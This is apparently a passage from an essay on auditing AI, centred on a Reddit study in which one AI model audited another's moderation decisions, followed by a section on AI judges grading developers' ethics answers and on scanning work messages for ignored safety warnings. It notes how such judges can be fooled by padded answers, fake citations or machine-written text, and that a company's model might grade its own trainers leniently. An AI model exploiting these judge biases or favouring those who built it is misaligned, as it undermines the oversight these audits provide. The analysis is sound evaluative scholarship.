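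None of these remedies deals with shared authorship, because a company could use human reviewers, outside judges and planted cases and still leave its own scandals out of the rubric. Publishing the rubric would let outsiders notice the omission. It would also tell developers exactly what to train for, so an auditor should publish the criteria but keep the test transcripts private and replace them regularly. A company that controls its own rubric can still ignore complaints, so publication helps only if someone, such as a regulator or professional body, can require the company to add the missing question.

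### Reddit's four replies

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, Reddit researchers O'Herlihy and Català (2026) tried to answer the circularity charge. They had an AI model audit more than 193,000 content moderation decisions that another AI model had made for research purposes. The auditor saw each post, the rules of Reddit and the relevant community, and the proposed decision to keep or remove the post. It had to explain its reasoning, cite a rule and state whether the rules could also support the opposite decision before classifying the proposed decision as clearly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible.

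In a sample representative of normal traffic, the auditor rated 92.3 per cent of the moderation model's decisions defensible, though the model scored only 45.7 per cent on a standard measure of agreement with human moderators. When the model kept a post that moderators removed, the auditor rated its decision defensible about four times out of five.

A sceptic could say that this shows only that one AI model was lenient towards another. O'Herlihy and Català offer four replies.

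They first point to the gap between the two measures, arguing that an auditor that simply preferred the moderation model's decisions would have found few of them defensible. This seems backwards. An auditor biased in the model's favour would find many of its decisions defensible, as this one did, so the gap is no answer to the sceptic.

The reply based on human judgement is much stronger. The researchers asked 121 people to rate 30 cases, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's. This evidence comes from outside the AI systems and suggests that the auditor's standard for a defensible decision is fairly close to most people's. However, 30 cases are too few to show which kinds of rule the auditor tends to misread.

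Next, the researchers had the auditor assess 37,286 decisions from the community r/AskReddit three times, with increasingly detailed versions of the same rules. It judged the opposite decision to be defensible too in 18.2 per cent of cases when given only the rules' titles, 8.8 per cent when given short descriptions, and 7.4 per cent when given the full text. An auditor that ignored the rules and followed its own preferences should have given the same results each time. The experiment therefore shows that the auditor responds to the content of the rules, but it doesn't show that the auditor understands them correctly, because it might misread a rule and become more confident as the rule got longer.

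The remaining argument for trusting the auditor is that two of its measurements agree. The cases it called ambiguous also tended to be those where its estimated probabilities varied more when it repeated the audit. But both measurements come from the same model, so their agreement is evidence that the auditor is consistent, and an auditor that made the same mistakes each time would also be consistent.

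The argument against circularity therefore rests mainly on those 30 human-checked cases, with some support from the experiment on the rules. A few hundred more human-checked cases, chosen to cover different kinds of rule, would probably strengthen it more than another hundred thousand automated audits.

The researchers also tested the auditor and an additional check on deliberately bad cases. Together, the two caught 115 of 123 decisions that the researchers had reversed, but only 54 of 77 decisions with spurious justifications. The hardest cases cited a real rule and stretched its meaning. Ethical principles are probably easier to stretch, since most are vaguer than a rule about what people may post.

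An audit like this would suit a minimum standard, such as a rule that an AI system must tell users about its known limits. It could also catch mistakes that go unnoticed because the model and the human reviewers agree. In about 6 per cent of the Reddit cases, the model and the moderators agreed but the auditor found no rule to support their decision. But the auditor cannot tell whether a rule is fair. Reddit and its communities wrote the rules, and Reddit employed both researchers.

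### Grading developers' answers

An AI judge could also mark what developers write about ethics. It could mark open-ended answers, including interviews like those Kohlberg used, much faster than a trained person can. The Defining Issues Test doesn't need a judge, because its scoring is mechanical.

An AI judge might reward the wrong things. According to the University of Notre Dame, a team led by its researcher Xiangliang Zhang and colleagues at IBM identified 12 kinds of bias in AI judges. Some judges gave higher marks to longer answers of the same quality. Fake citations or an emotional tone could also affect the result. A developer who padded an essay and cited a nonexistent code of ethics might therefore outscore one who wrote, "I would tell my manager and keep a copy of the email." A developer who pasted in a chatbot's answer might score even higher if the judge was biased toward machine-written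 text.

An AI company might also use its own model to mark the people who trained it, which would be a new form of shared authorship. If a whole team thought it acceptable to release a product with a known fault, the model they trained might well give that opinion a good mark.

Judging developers by their conduct would be more useful. The Etzionis suggested that people could use ethics bots to learn how they actually behave, for example that they gave less to charity than they thought. An employer could use a similar program to search work messages for safety warnings that nobody answered. Anthropic has already used Slack messages and other work records to build its automation index.

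But the Etzionis meant for people to choose this for themselves, and developers who knew a program was searching their messages might stop putting warnings in writing. Most of the people the program flagged would probably be innocent, as in the example of screening 1,000 developers. A safer program would find unanswered warnings without giving anyone a score. A person could then read the messages and ask the developer what happened.
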